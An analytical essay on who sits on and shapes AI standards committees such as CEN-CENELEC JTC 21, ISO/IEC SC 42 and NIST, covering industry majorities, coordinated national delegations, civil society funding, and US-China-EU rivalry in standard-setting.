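The Ombudsman had asked about consultants, but the Commission's summary has no category for them. It does mention "independents". Since experts formally speak only for themselves, a self-employed consultant could honestly claim that label. It would be harder to justify for an employee of Deloitte or Ernst & Young, which each have several people on the committee.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures show how much this choice could matter. The table gives the share of members from outside industry under different assumptions.

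| The 29 unexplained members | Consultants count as industry | Consultants count as independents |
|---|---|---|
| All outside industry | 65 of 143 (45%) | 89 of 143 (62%) |
| Left out | 36 of 114 (32%) | 60 of 114 (53%) |
| All in industry | 36 of 143 (25%) | 60 of 143 (42%) |

Moving all 24 consultants out of the corporate group turns the corporate majority into a minority, unless at least 18 of the 29 unexplained members work in industry. If none of the 29 do, moving seven consultants is enough. "More than half" could mean 51 per cent, so the two counts may differ by only a few people.

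Different categories could therefore explain the whole disagreement between the two counts, but so could a low response rate or changes in membership. The Commission had paid for projects to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small firms, and some may have joined between the counts. CEN-CENELEC could settle this by publishing the questionnaire's categories, the number of replies in each and the number of people who received it.

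### National committees

The national standards bodies, which vote on JTC 21's drafts, each work out a position in a "mirror committee" at home, and a few publish the membership. Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of these committees:

- In France, industry had more than half the members, academics and researchers 18 per cent, and civil society 4 per cent.
- In Britain, industry again had more than half. About one member in five was an academic, and two of the 89 came from civil society.
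- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Philips had more branches on the committee than there were civil society organisations.

These figures seem to me better evidence of an industry majority than the LinkedIn search, because they come from membership lists. They cover only three countries, but they suggest that civil society is scarcer on the committees that can vote. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work, but none of them can vote.

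### SC 42, the IEEE and poorer countries

Much less is known about who sits on SC 42, the international committee. Corporate Europe Observatory fell back on a 2004 study of ISO, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants, researchers less than a tenth and NGOs 3 per cent. That study predates SC 42 and covered many kinds of standards.

More recently, Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards connected with JTC 21's work. Six of the seven represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Civil society groups also find the international work harder to follow. None of the contributors to the ETUC newsletter could attend SC 42's meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they reported on it from the documents.

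Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the IEEE's AI committees, or the share of SC 42's experts who come from poorer countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how a lack of money, computing power and trained specialists keeps many countries out of AI governance. But its discussion of standards bodies covers broad principles from organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, not seats at ISO, IEC or the IEEE.

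Even an exact figure could mislead. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* begins with four people in the working group on foundational standards. Two had offered to contribute but then gave "no further response", and one of those two had left the organisation he was registered under.

### Members who write and members who watch

The workload is heavy enough that many members probably do little. One SC 42 working group, whose projects include bias and human oversight, reported 41 teleconferences since the committee's April 2024 meeting (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, working group progress report). In JTC 21, the 2025 draft on quality management drew more than 1,100 comments and the one on risk management more than 1,300. In March 2025, according to ETUC, JTC 21 issued a paper with tips for managing the stress of heavy workloads.

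A count of members gives equal weight to an engineer whose employer pays for full-time standards work, who can read all the comments on a draft, and a volunteer who may manage one meeting a month. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and "maximum five" wrote the standards. This is one anonymous person's estimate for one country, but if it is roughly right, the affiliations of those five matter more than those of the other members.

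In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board made this concentration official for six of the most delayed standards. It asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish them. The working groups would then see the drafts for final comments. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

EU-funded organisations also participate to different degrees, which a membership list would not show. ANEC receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year for all its standards work and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ECOS, which represents environmental interests, receives 833,000 euros and, according to the Commission, seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. ETUC receives 366,000 euros and is active in several working groups.

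### One company, several countries

JTC 21's internal list shows only each expert's national body, so it does not show when experts from different countries work for the same company. A company with offices across Europe may join the national body in each of those countries and seek a seat in each delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They have to present the position agreed by their national body.

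National labels can also hide civil society participants. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Equinet, which brings together Europe's equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights came under their own names, but people from the non-profit SaferAI came in national delegations. At least 12 of CEN's 34 member countries had nobody there.

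Consultants are the hardest to classify because they don't have to disclose publicly who pays them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources claimed that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. A consultant doing that should be counted as industry, but one who advises hospitals on buying AI may want stricter standards than those companies do. Counting all 24 consultants as industry, or all as non-industry, is therefore a guess. Publishing only their employers would not solve the problem, because who their clients are matters more.

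### Does the committee need so many people from industry?

The Commission does not accept that a large industry presence is a fault. In January 2025 it called the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that JTC 21 had clearly more experts from civil society than the committees for other product safety laws. A year later it reported a majority from outside industry, but still described industry's role as central.

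Committees need technical expertise, which is a good reason to include company engineers but a weaker reason to give them a majority. University researchers can also design tests, and several engineers from the same company add less expertise than one each from several companies.

The comparison with other safety laws is not very reassuring either. JTC 21 has to deal with discrimination, so it needs more people who understand equality law than a committee on toys does, and having more does not show that it has enough.

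## Participants' accounts of influence

Three studies have interviewed participants in standards committees. Participants can describe the committees' arguments and who wins them, which a membership list can't show, but most of them have taken a side.

The oldest study is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which combined an analysis of law and policy with interviews with experts working on standards for the AI Act and with civil society organisations that knew the Act. It concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle the legal and political questions that the Act's requirements raise. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it appeared in March 2023, before the Act had passed and two months after JTC 21 set up its task group on inclusiveness.

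Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed "over ten people" for its 2025 article on JTC 21. A few spoke under their own names, including the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, and Camille Dornier, who had followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC. The group doesn't explain in the article how it chose its interviewees, and none of those named represented a large technology company.

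The most careful account is Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which reports interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts. The interviews took place between April and October 2024 and lasted from half an hour to three hours. The interviewees, all anonymous, came from large and small companies, universities, public authorities and consumer groups. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reported the first results. Gornet also joined the French national body and attended meetings. But ten of the 16 interviewees had registered through that body, and Gornet suspected that many saw the interviews as a chance to promote their positions.

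The interviews in all three studies took place before the first draft standard for the AI Act went to public enquiry in October 2025, so the interviewees could describe attempts to influence the drafts but not how much those attempts affected the published text.

### Supplying the first draft

A working group often starts without a draft and issues an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies respond by submitting their internal policies, because a standard close to what they already do is easy for them to follow. The other participants then have to debate a text that a company wrote.

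Small companies do this as well. One of Gornet's interviewees, who runs a small company, wants as many countries as possible to adopt the company's definitions, so that customers will find that its product matches the document they are using.

Public evidence supports this part of the interviews. The membership counts showed that companies employed most of the editors of the related international standards. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then became JTC 21's editor for the same item. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee's progress chart, which showed that more than a third of the standards in preparation were highly similar to international ones.

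An editor has to collect comments and look for consensus, so a company that holds the job can't write whatever it likes. Writing the first version still helps, because anyone who wants to remove a paragraph needs arguments and allies, while its author only has to defend it.

### Several delegations, one employer

Interviewees said that one company can have employees in several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands at once and voiced similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager".

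An academic told Gornet that seven people from seven countries objected to a proposal within ten seconds, and that all of them worked for the same team leader. The two stories are so similar that they may describe one incident, perhaps told twice by the same person. It is safer to count them as one report.

Others have reported similar behaviour. Dornier described an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country, and two more of Gornet's interviewees reported coordinated objections. The lists that some national bodies publish confirm that the same large companies sit on several national committees. The practice is therefore fairly well corroborated, but nobody has measured how common it is, and colleagues may agree without being told to.

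The tactic works because somebody has to judge whether a proposal has consensus, and seven objections from one company look like opposition from seven countries if nobody knows who employs the speakers. Experts at JTC 21's plenary meetings only have to give their name and country. Gornet's academic interviewee believed that pointing out that speakers shared an employer would breach the code of conduct.

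According to the same interviewee, most working groups now ask experts to name their employers, which should make the tactic easier to spot. Members also proposed recording the plenary meetings, but the committee rejected the idea by consensus.

### Consultants and their clients

Four of Gornet's interviewees said that companies hire consultants to represent them. One, from a very large technology company, complained that a consultant comes to a meeting "but you don't know who he works for".

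They disagreed about who does this most. The academic thought it was mainly Chinese companies trying to counter American ones. The interviewee from the technology company said that American companies do it too but that Chinese companies pay several times as much, a claim that a competitor of Chinese companies has a motive to make.

This is the least corroborated mechanism. Corporate Europe Observatory heard similar claims, but neither study names a consultant's client or cites a contract. The interviewees may still be right about some of the committee's consultants.

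### Outlasting the others

One of Gornet's interviewees said that an expert can block a standard by spending three hours on a paragraph and returning to the same sentence until the others get fed up and leave, and that nobody has the right to stop the expert. Another recalled that it took two years to write two paragraphs of the proposal for what was then meant to be the main standard for the AI Act.

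Long meetings are a greater burden for some members than for others. The owner of the small company spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. The academic estimated that an expert who follows everything has up to 11 hours of meetings a week across JTC 21 and SC 42, sometimes attending two at once on separate computers. A company's standards expert is paid for these hours, but an academic usually gets no extra pay and has less time to publish, and the finished standard doesn't name its contributors.

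ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that large technology companies' staff attend for up to 80 hours a week. Given Gornet's figures, that is hard to believe of one person, but it could be the combined total for a whole team.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay so that the work would stay at the international level.

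The motive for delay is much harder to establish. Gornet's interviewees also blamed delays on complicated procedures and on newcomers who reopened settled questions. One thought civil society experts slowed the work because they knew less about the technology. An expert who spends three hours on a paragraph may also have found a serious mistake in it.

### Process standards instead of firm requirements

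Large companies are also said to prefer international standards that describe good procedures over European ones that set enforceable requirements. This claim has the strongest evidence, partly because the evidence doesn't come only from the companies' opponents. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements.

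An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that lobbying had left many international texts with only recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money." A European standard needs requirements, because a company that follows only recommendations gets no presumption of conformity.

Gornet's interviewees said that texts become vague when experts from large companies argue that the field is too immature for numerical measures, or submit comments that delete important words. One complaint was about the international standard on AI terminology, which defines "performance" as a "measurable result". This definition doesn't distinguish good performance from bad, even for a hiring tool that rejects every suitable applicant.

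The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, which confirms that the international standard fell short of the law. An insider told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition of risk in ISO and IEC standards would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The insider said no one in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

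Large companies' influence has limits, at least when officials are willing to use their power. The companies lost when JTC 21 agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the EU ended up with a separate standard, EN 18286. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry had also opposed the plan for a main European standard, and that the Commission's support had saved it.

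Some people have good reasons for preferring procedures to fixed limits. One interviewee defended ISO/IEC 42001 because fixed technical limits can become obsolete. Another warned that precise but badly chosen requirements could ruin companies. Some civil society experts want standards to require transparency instead of setting limits, because they don't think a committee should decide how far a system may interfere with people's rights.

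Small companies often want clear instructions, which save them from working out the law themselves. That can make them useful allies for consumer groups fighting vague wording, though they will not necessarily support a clear requirement if it is expensive to meet.

### How industry participants respond

The same interviewee who complained about consultants admitted to Gornet, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying." This admission is stronger evidence than an accusation from a rival. But this interviewee and another from a very large technology company argued that the committee needs their companies' knowledge. Some experts from outside such companies agreed.

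Experts with long careers in standards work tended to defend the procedures, which they said had matured over many years. All but one of the 16 would have changed something.

Industry isn't a single bloc either. Chinese companies sometimes join academics to stop an American proposal. The owner of the small company blamed large European firms for not taking part, saying they stay away because they can't see a return on the work within a quarter or a year. Another interviewee knew of companies that spend tens of millions on making AI robust but send nobody to help define "robustness". American companies would probably have less influence if these firms took part, but consumers and workers would not gain any.

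### Consumers, workers and rights groups

According to European Commission figures, the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive a total of about 4.2 million euros a year. Small Business Standards (SBS) gets the most, 1.65 million. The grants cover standards for everything from toys to machinery. If an employee costs 90,000 euros a year, the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) grant of 366,000 euros pays for about four people to do all of this work. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that just combining everyone's feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job.

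SBS also has real influence as convenor of the working group that wrote EN 18286, since a convenor runs the meetings and judges whether the group has reached consensus. But SBS represents businesses, including small firms that sell AI, so its interests will sometimes differ from those of the people AI systems assess. ETUC and ANEC lead the task group on inclusiveness, which gives them a say in who takes part. This is less direct than a say in what a standard requires.

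The grants have no category for equality or children's rights because the law behind them dates from 2012, when standards dealt mostly with products. Some rights groups take part anyway. The European Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants. The equality bodies in Equinet handle discrimination complaints, so they know about failures that an engineer may never have seen.

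The Ada Lovelace Institute studied civil society's participation when few groups were involved. More are involved now, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) still describes the involvement of academia and civil society as limited, often because they lack resources or awareness.

Newcomers also struggle with the procedures. A member of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents, while some colleagues had twenty years of experience and knew the rules by heart. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to join the work at ISO and IEC. Dornier thought they would need twice the resources to take part.

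To compensate, civil society groups concentrate on a few standards and look for allies among academics and small firms. One of Gornet's interviewees summed up the strategy as "contribute, contribute, contribute". This can work in a group where few people write anything.

ANEC wants the EU to deal with some of these problems when it revises its standards law. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that consumers remain poorly represented on many national committees. ANEC also warns that faster procedures must not make the work less inclusive. The warning is reasonable, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) turned to experts who were already active when they wanted to speed up six late drafts. That helps civil society experts already in the group but makes it harder for new ones to join.

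### Did they change a clause?

Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference. They may well be right, but neither the Observatory's article nor Gornet's thesis names a clause that a consumer group, trade union or rights group changed.

The dispute over the definition of risk comes closest to an example of rights groups influencing a standard. The final approach suited them, but the published accounts credit the Commission and unnamed experts. A rights group might also have proposed the informative annex on fundamental rights in EN 18286, but outsiders can't tell who proposed it without the minutes.

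Changes are easier to trace when they go through a public procedure. In 2014 France objected to a harmonised standard for measuring how much radio energy the body absorbs from a phone. Gornet recounts that the standard allowed tests with the phone up to 25 millimetres from the body, although people commonly carry phones within 5 millimetres. The French radio agency's measurements supported the objection. The Commission then added a warning to the standard's official reference that the test distance should be no more than a few millimetres.

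France had a formal right to object, which ANEC and ETUC lack. Gornet knows of no such objection that succeeded on grounds of fundamental rights.

Consumer groups and unions could provide better evidence of their influence. CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy, as the European Commission describes it, lets contributors keep using their own material if this doesn't harm the common work. That seems to allow ANEC or ETUC to publish the amendments they proposed. Anyone could then compare these with the enquiry draft and the final standard. A match would not prove that their amendment caused the change, since others may have asked for the same thing, but it would be more evidence than outsiders have now.

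Without such evidence, it remains unclear whether these groups have won changes that cost the leading companies money.

### What AI safety researchers contribute

Some researchers worry less about unfair hiring tools than about the most capable AI models, which might help with mass-casualty attacks or escape human control. They have influenced standards work mostly from outside, by writing documents that a committee or agency can use.

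SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI, takes part directly in JTC 21 through staff who attend in national delegations. This route has an advantage over Equinet's because members of a national committee can help decide how their country votes. But a national delegate has to present the committee's agreed position, even when SaferAI would prefer something stricter. SaferAI also published its own framework for frontier models in 2025, under which a company decides how much risk is tolerable and then sets measurable thresholds that show when it needs stronger safeguards.

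The AI Standards Lab writes text for committees to reuse. In 2024 its researchers helped compile a catalogue of ways general-purpose AI can cause harm and measures against them. The catalogue is in the public domain, so committees can copy passages without asking permission. This makes it easy to supply a first draft, but someone on the committee still has to propose the text and defend it.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has concentrated on NIST. Its researchers recommended in 2022 that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework address catastrophic risks, and in 2023 they published a detailed guide to applying the framework to general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute also commented on NIST's drafts.

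NIST's final framework advises developers to safely stop developing and deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. This advice is the best candidate for text that safety researchers influenced, but it doesn't prove they did, because others also sent comments and NIST's staff could have reached the same view themselves. NIST published the comments it received, so outsiders can at least see who asked for what, which they can't do for JTC 21.

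Government AI safety institutes can contribute to standard-setting with more authority than a non-profit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes researcher Kristina Fort's proposal that these institutes supply technical expertise to their countries' members in the international standards bodies. Fort also argues that the institutes could develop standards faster than the joint ISO/IEC committee, although people might see their standards as less legitimate.

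The American institute, which is part of NIST, drafted guidance in 2024 on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In 2025 the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It may still give good technical advice, but other countries have reason to check whether that advice also serves American companies.

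### Is committee work worth their time?

Few people can both test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and write a usable requirement. Working on standards takes time away from their research or from advising governments.

The best argument for joining is that so few people do the work. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups, so one more committed expert would make a noticeable difference. National bodies badly need recruits and sometimes quickly give newcomers leading roles.

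Joining early also matters, because a definition becomes much harder to change once several standards share it. The dispute over the definition of risk might have been shorter if someone had objected while SC 42 was still writing its first AI standards.

One interviewee gave three years as the minimum for a project. At 300 hours a year, a researcher would spend 900 hours on a single standard, about half a year of full-time work, with no publication at the end. Other members can still delay or weaken the text, and the researcher's presence may make a weak standard look more credible than it is.

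The Commission's request to JTC 21 leaves out general-purpose models, which is a further problem for researchers concerned with frontier models. ETUC reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC also postponed any new proposal not directly linked to that request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. A safety researcher's proposal for frontier models would therefore have had to wait.

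The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gave researchers a more direct route to influence. Its chairs and vice-chairs included academics such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about extreme risks. The Commission received 430 submissions during an early consultation. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, so researchers who chose this route also faced companies with better access.

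Safety researchers would have a much stronger reason to join JTC 21 if the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models, since that standard could give developers a presumption of conformity. They would then do best to join before the first draft is written, with text ready. Until the Commission makes such a request, it seems better to have a few experts follow the committee and a larger number write reusable material than to send many specialists to its meetings, because expertise is scarce.

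## Evidence of competition between the United States, China and the EU

Some participants in JTC 21 described American and Chinese companies working against each other. Governments often treat AI standards as a contest between countries. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told American officials to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies. There is good evidence that China takes part in far more standards work than it used to, but much less evidence that its participation has changed what the standards require.

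### The American system

American companies write most US standards in private organisations, which they support with membership fees and their engineers' time. ANSI, which represents the United States at ISO and IEC, is also private. Under a 1995 law, federal agencies must use private standards where practical instead of writing their own. Nobody sets priorities for the whole system, so a subject usually gets a standard when enough companies want one.

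NIST, which Congress funds, can't order a private body to write a standard or a company to follow one. It mostly brings people together and supplies text. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about two years after Congress asked for one.

In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts" of standards. Its staff collect comments, write a preliminary text and give it to a private standards body, which can change it freely. The first topics were how to document models and datasets and how to test AI systems. This process means that a public agency supplies the first draft instead of a company. Sending NIST a comment also takes a small organisation much less time than joining a committee.

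NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and NIST wants them to be secure and to work with each other.

American policy has changed more in tone than in substance. The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy already called for more American participation, but it also described "good-faith engagement on the technical merits" as essential to standards bodies. The Trump administration talks more about rivalry, but both administrations left the drafting of standards to the private sector.

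### The Chinese system

In China, the state sets the priorities for standards. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, explains that the Standardisation Administration of China (SAC) approves projects and represents the country at ISO and IEC, while the industry ministry represents it at the ITU. China also has a national AI committee that mirrors the international SC 42. The national committee's secretariat is at CESI, an institute under the industry ministry, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*.

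Much of what outsiders know about this committee comes from SESEC, a project that European standards bodies, the European Commission and EFTA fund to follow Chinese standards work. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) names ministry guidelines from 2024 as the committee's main guiding document. The guidelines set targets for 2026 of at least 50 national and sector standards and participation in at least 20 international ones. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the head of SAC and a vice minister of industry both stressed faster revision of standards at a meeting in May 2026.

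Companies still do much of the drafting. China's national committee had 602 member companies in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the leaders of a project to grade how well businesses use AI. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two national standards for large language models.

*Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), by the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, reports that the Chinese state has offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many experts they send to international standards bodies or how many proposals they submit. Companies paid per proposal will submit more of them, good or bad, which is a reason to distrust any measure of influence that counts proposals.

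Beijing has also tried to loosen its control over standard-setting. Fuchs, in *Cooperation and contestation*, describes reforms since 2014 intended to make it more market-driven, including a 2017 law meant to reduce the share of mandatory standards. But "voluntary" can be misleading in China. SESEC (2026) reports that CESI will run pilot assessments against one voluntary AI standard in software, finance, internet and defence companies. It warns European firms that state-affiliated and large private customers may soon ask them for such an assessment. This would resemble a hospital's demand for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, except that CESI, a state institute, would be organising the demand.

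By July 2025 China had published 83 national AI standards and 53 sector standards. SESEC's December report gives a total of 344, but that includes standards China only plans to write, and the report describes the same 83 national standards only as "identified" by July. I would not rely on any exact count, but China clearly produces AI standards quickly. One reason is a lighter kind of document called technical guidance. Committees planned to finish three of these, on AI models for industry, within nine months.

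### The European system and the exclusion of ETSI

The European Commission sets priorities through its standardisation requests. Companies and national bodies do most of the work and bear most of the cost, while EU grants support groups such as consumers and trade unions. The first AI standard under the 2023 request appeared in July 2026.

The Commission sent that request to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, although ETSI had worked on AI security since 2019. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the EU "reportedly" thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. It names no source for this motive, which is therefore less certain than the exclusion itself.

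ETSI's structure makes the explanation plausible. Companies, including foreign ones with offices in Europe, can join ETSI directly and vote on much of its work, which they cannot do at CEN and CENELEC. Under the 2022 change in EU law that also led CEN to count some votes twice, only the national standards bodies of EU and EEA countries may decide whether ETSI accepts a Commission request for a standard, starts the project and adopts the text.

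These rules limit who can vote on standards, but not who can help draft them. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified on JTC 21 worked for American companies. One expert said that a reason for making standards in Europe was to have only Europeans present, but remembered meetings "where I have been the only European in the room". Leaving ETSI out did not keep foreign companies away from the drafts, if that was the Commission's aim.

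| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets priorities** | Companies and private bodies, with suggestions from NIST | SAC and the industry ministry | The Commission, through requests |
| **Who pays** | Companies; Congress funds NIST | The state and companies | Companies and national bodies, with some EU grants |
| **Early results** | NIST's framework, January 2023 | 83 national and 53 sector standards by July 2025 | First requested standard, July 2026 |

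The last row compares very different documents. A Chinese standard may deal with the interface between two kinds of chip, whereas EN 18286 had to satisfy a law on safety and fundamental rights.

### Who holds the posts

Researchers often measure a country's influence by counting the chairs, convenors and secretariats it supplies. The United States has the strongest position in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. Wael William Diab, an American, has led SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027.

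ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 19 posts, most of them convenorships:

| Country | Posts |
|---|---|
| United States | 4 |
| Ireland | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

China's post is convenor of the group on computational methods. Ireland leads the groups on foundational standards, which produced ISO/IEC 42001, and on trustworthiness, which covers bias, and those subjects matter more to a regulator. According to SESEC's December report, China also leads the group on data, but SC 42's own list from September 2025 shows an American in that post. Unless the post changed hands that autumn, the Chinese committee overstated its position.

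Nationality can also be a poor guide to whose interests an officer knows best. Diab, an American, was a senior director at Huawei when he became chair of SC 42. A count of chairs in 2018 would have listed his position under the United States if it went by nationality, but under China if it went by employer. This doesn't mean that he favoured Huawei, since a chair has to be neutral.

The best long-term figures come from the United States Studies Centre and cover all subjects, not just AI. China held 21 secretariats and convenorships at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, which put it third in the world. At the IEC, its secretariats rose from six in 2012 to 15 in 2024, when Germany had 38 and the United States 27. OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of the ISO posts in 2023. Non-members other than China held 4.5 per cent, which leaves between 11 and 12 per cent for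 China.

The centre compared posts with patents and scientific articles and found that China had fewer posts than its research output would suggest, while European countries had more. The comparison isn't very precise, because state subsidies may have inflated the number of Chinese patents, but it counts against the idea that China has gained more posts than its technical strength justifies. The American research group CIRA, in *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), also describes China's gains in ISO as "small but growing".

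### Proposals, votes and final texts

In July 2025, China had 106 of the more than 800 experts registered with SC 42, or about one in eight. Chinese experts had led work on six of SC 42's 40 published documents (15 per cent) and were leading five of the 61 in progress (about 8 per cent).

Two of the six published documents are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. Of the six, the most relevant to safety is a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Chinese experts are also leading SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, and this guidance could become more important than any of the six.

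The delegation that leads a project usually supplies its editor, but the United States often does not fill this role. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the editors that SC 42 reappointed in October 2020 for eleven documents. British editors had four of the documents, German and French editors two each, and Chinese, Indian and Japanese editors one each. None of the editors came from an American delegation, although the United States held the chair and the secretariat. American companies may still have been well represented, because an editor from the German or British delegation can work for an American company.

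Each of SC 42's 49 participating members has one vote, so large countries have little advantage in voting. If all 49 voted, a text would need 33 votes to reach ISO's two-thirds threshold. As elsewhere at ISO, Europe gains from having many countries, provided they have joined the committee and agree with each other.

Most of the committee's decisions are uncontested. At its October 2024 plenary, it passed resolutions 344 to 377 unanimously unless the record noted otherwise (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Such resolutions typically start projects or appoint people. Members can agree to start a project on bias and then disagree for two years over what it should require.

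None of these figures shows whether Chinese proposals changed the final texts. To find out, researchers would need to know which wording each country proposed, who opposed it and what survived, but the United States Studies Centre notes that ISO and IEC don't publish the necessary voting and submission records. Participants also tend to report achievements other than changes to the text. SESEC reproduces a list of a Chinese delegation's achievements at a JTC 1 meeting, which consists of items such as a new convenorship, approval to revise a standard and reports delivered by Chinese experts. These are real gains in status, but the list doesn't mention any clause that China won against opposition.

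### China at the ITU

The evidence of Chinese influence is stronger at the ITU. Chinese companies submitted 4 per cent of contributions to its telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55 per cent in 2021, according to research cited by the United States Studies Centre. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* reports that China also headed more of the ITU's study groups than any other country. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official who led the organisation from 2015 to 2022, publicly defended Huawei in the dispute over 5G security. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him in 2023.

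Chinese companies could submit 55 per cent of contributions to the ITU and have less than 55 per cent of the influence. For example, if they submitted 55 of 100 proposals, and the ITU adopted 10 of those and 20 of the other 45, they would account for a third of the adopted proposals. In a study for NIST, American companies said that ITU groups were receiving dozens of "low-quality proposals", which suggests that the rate of adoption may have been low. But weak proposals still take up time, and the companies said they made the groups work less well.

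The same study found that American industry considered the rules of ISO and IEC robust and saw only a minimal increase in China's effective influence there. I find this fairly convincing, because companies that compete with Huawei had strong reason to complain. But the study dates from 2022, and American companies benefit from the current arrangements at ISO.

Facial recognition is the best-known AI example. In 2019 the press reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics feared that poorer countries, which often adopt ITU standards as policy, would end up with rules written to suit Chinese equipment. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) includes the episode as one of its five case studies, and the White House evidently still had it in mind in 2025.

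The reports are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence of influence, which would depend on what the ITU adopted, how much other members had changed it and whether any government then bought different cameras. Many cities have installed facial recognition without an ITU standard.

Governments and companies have a reason to take AI work outside the ITU. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats SC 42 as the most active international body for AI standards and argues that a more politicised setting complicates the ITU's role. As with New IP, success in submitting proposals to the ITU may have little effect if the companies that build the technology follow another organisation's standards.

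### Is there a standards race?

AI standards look more like the coordination game of the two firms with rival designs than like a race, which only one side can win and the others would do better without. Each government would like its own companies' approach to become the common standard, but may also prefer a foreign standard to several incompatible ones. Governments can therefore cooperate in a committee and still be rivals.

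China's official plans include both international cooperation and competition for influence. SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025) summarises China's 2025 global governance action plan, which calls for international consensus on AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. The national AI committee has already adopted SC 42's standards on terminology and management systems. It also plans to submit more proposals, take more leading roles and turn Chinese standards into international ones. An American or German standards body would probably describe its own plans similarly.

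The work on generative AI risks shows how the two motives combine. Engineers from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the SC 42 guidance that China leads, and they proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They intend to use the international framework but change the technical content so much that the national standard would not count as an adoption of it. At the meeting SESEC observed in December 2025, many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first to give domestic industry an early advantage. Other countries would then get international guidance that its lead drafters don't plan to follow closely at home.

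A race to set standards seems most likely for AI agents. China is preparing nine guidance documents on matters such as how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools, and the drafters have said that some could become mandatory. NIST's initiative covers similar topics. These are partly interoperability standards, so being early is a big advantage, much more so than with a risk management standard.

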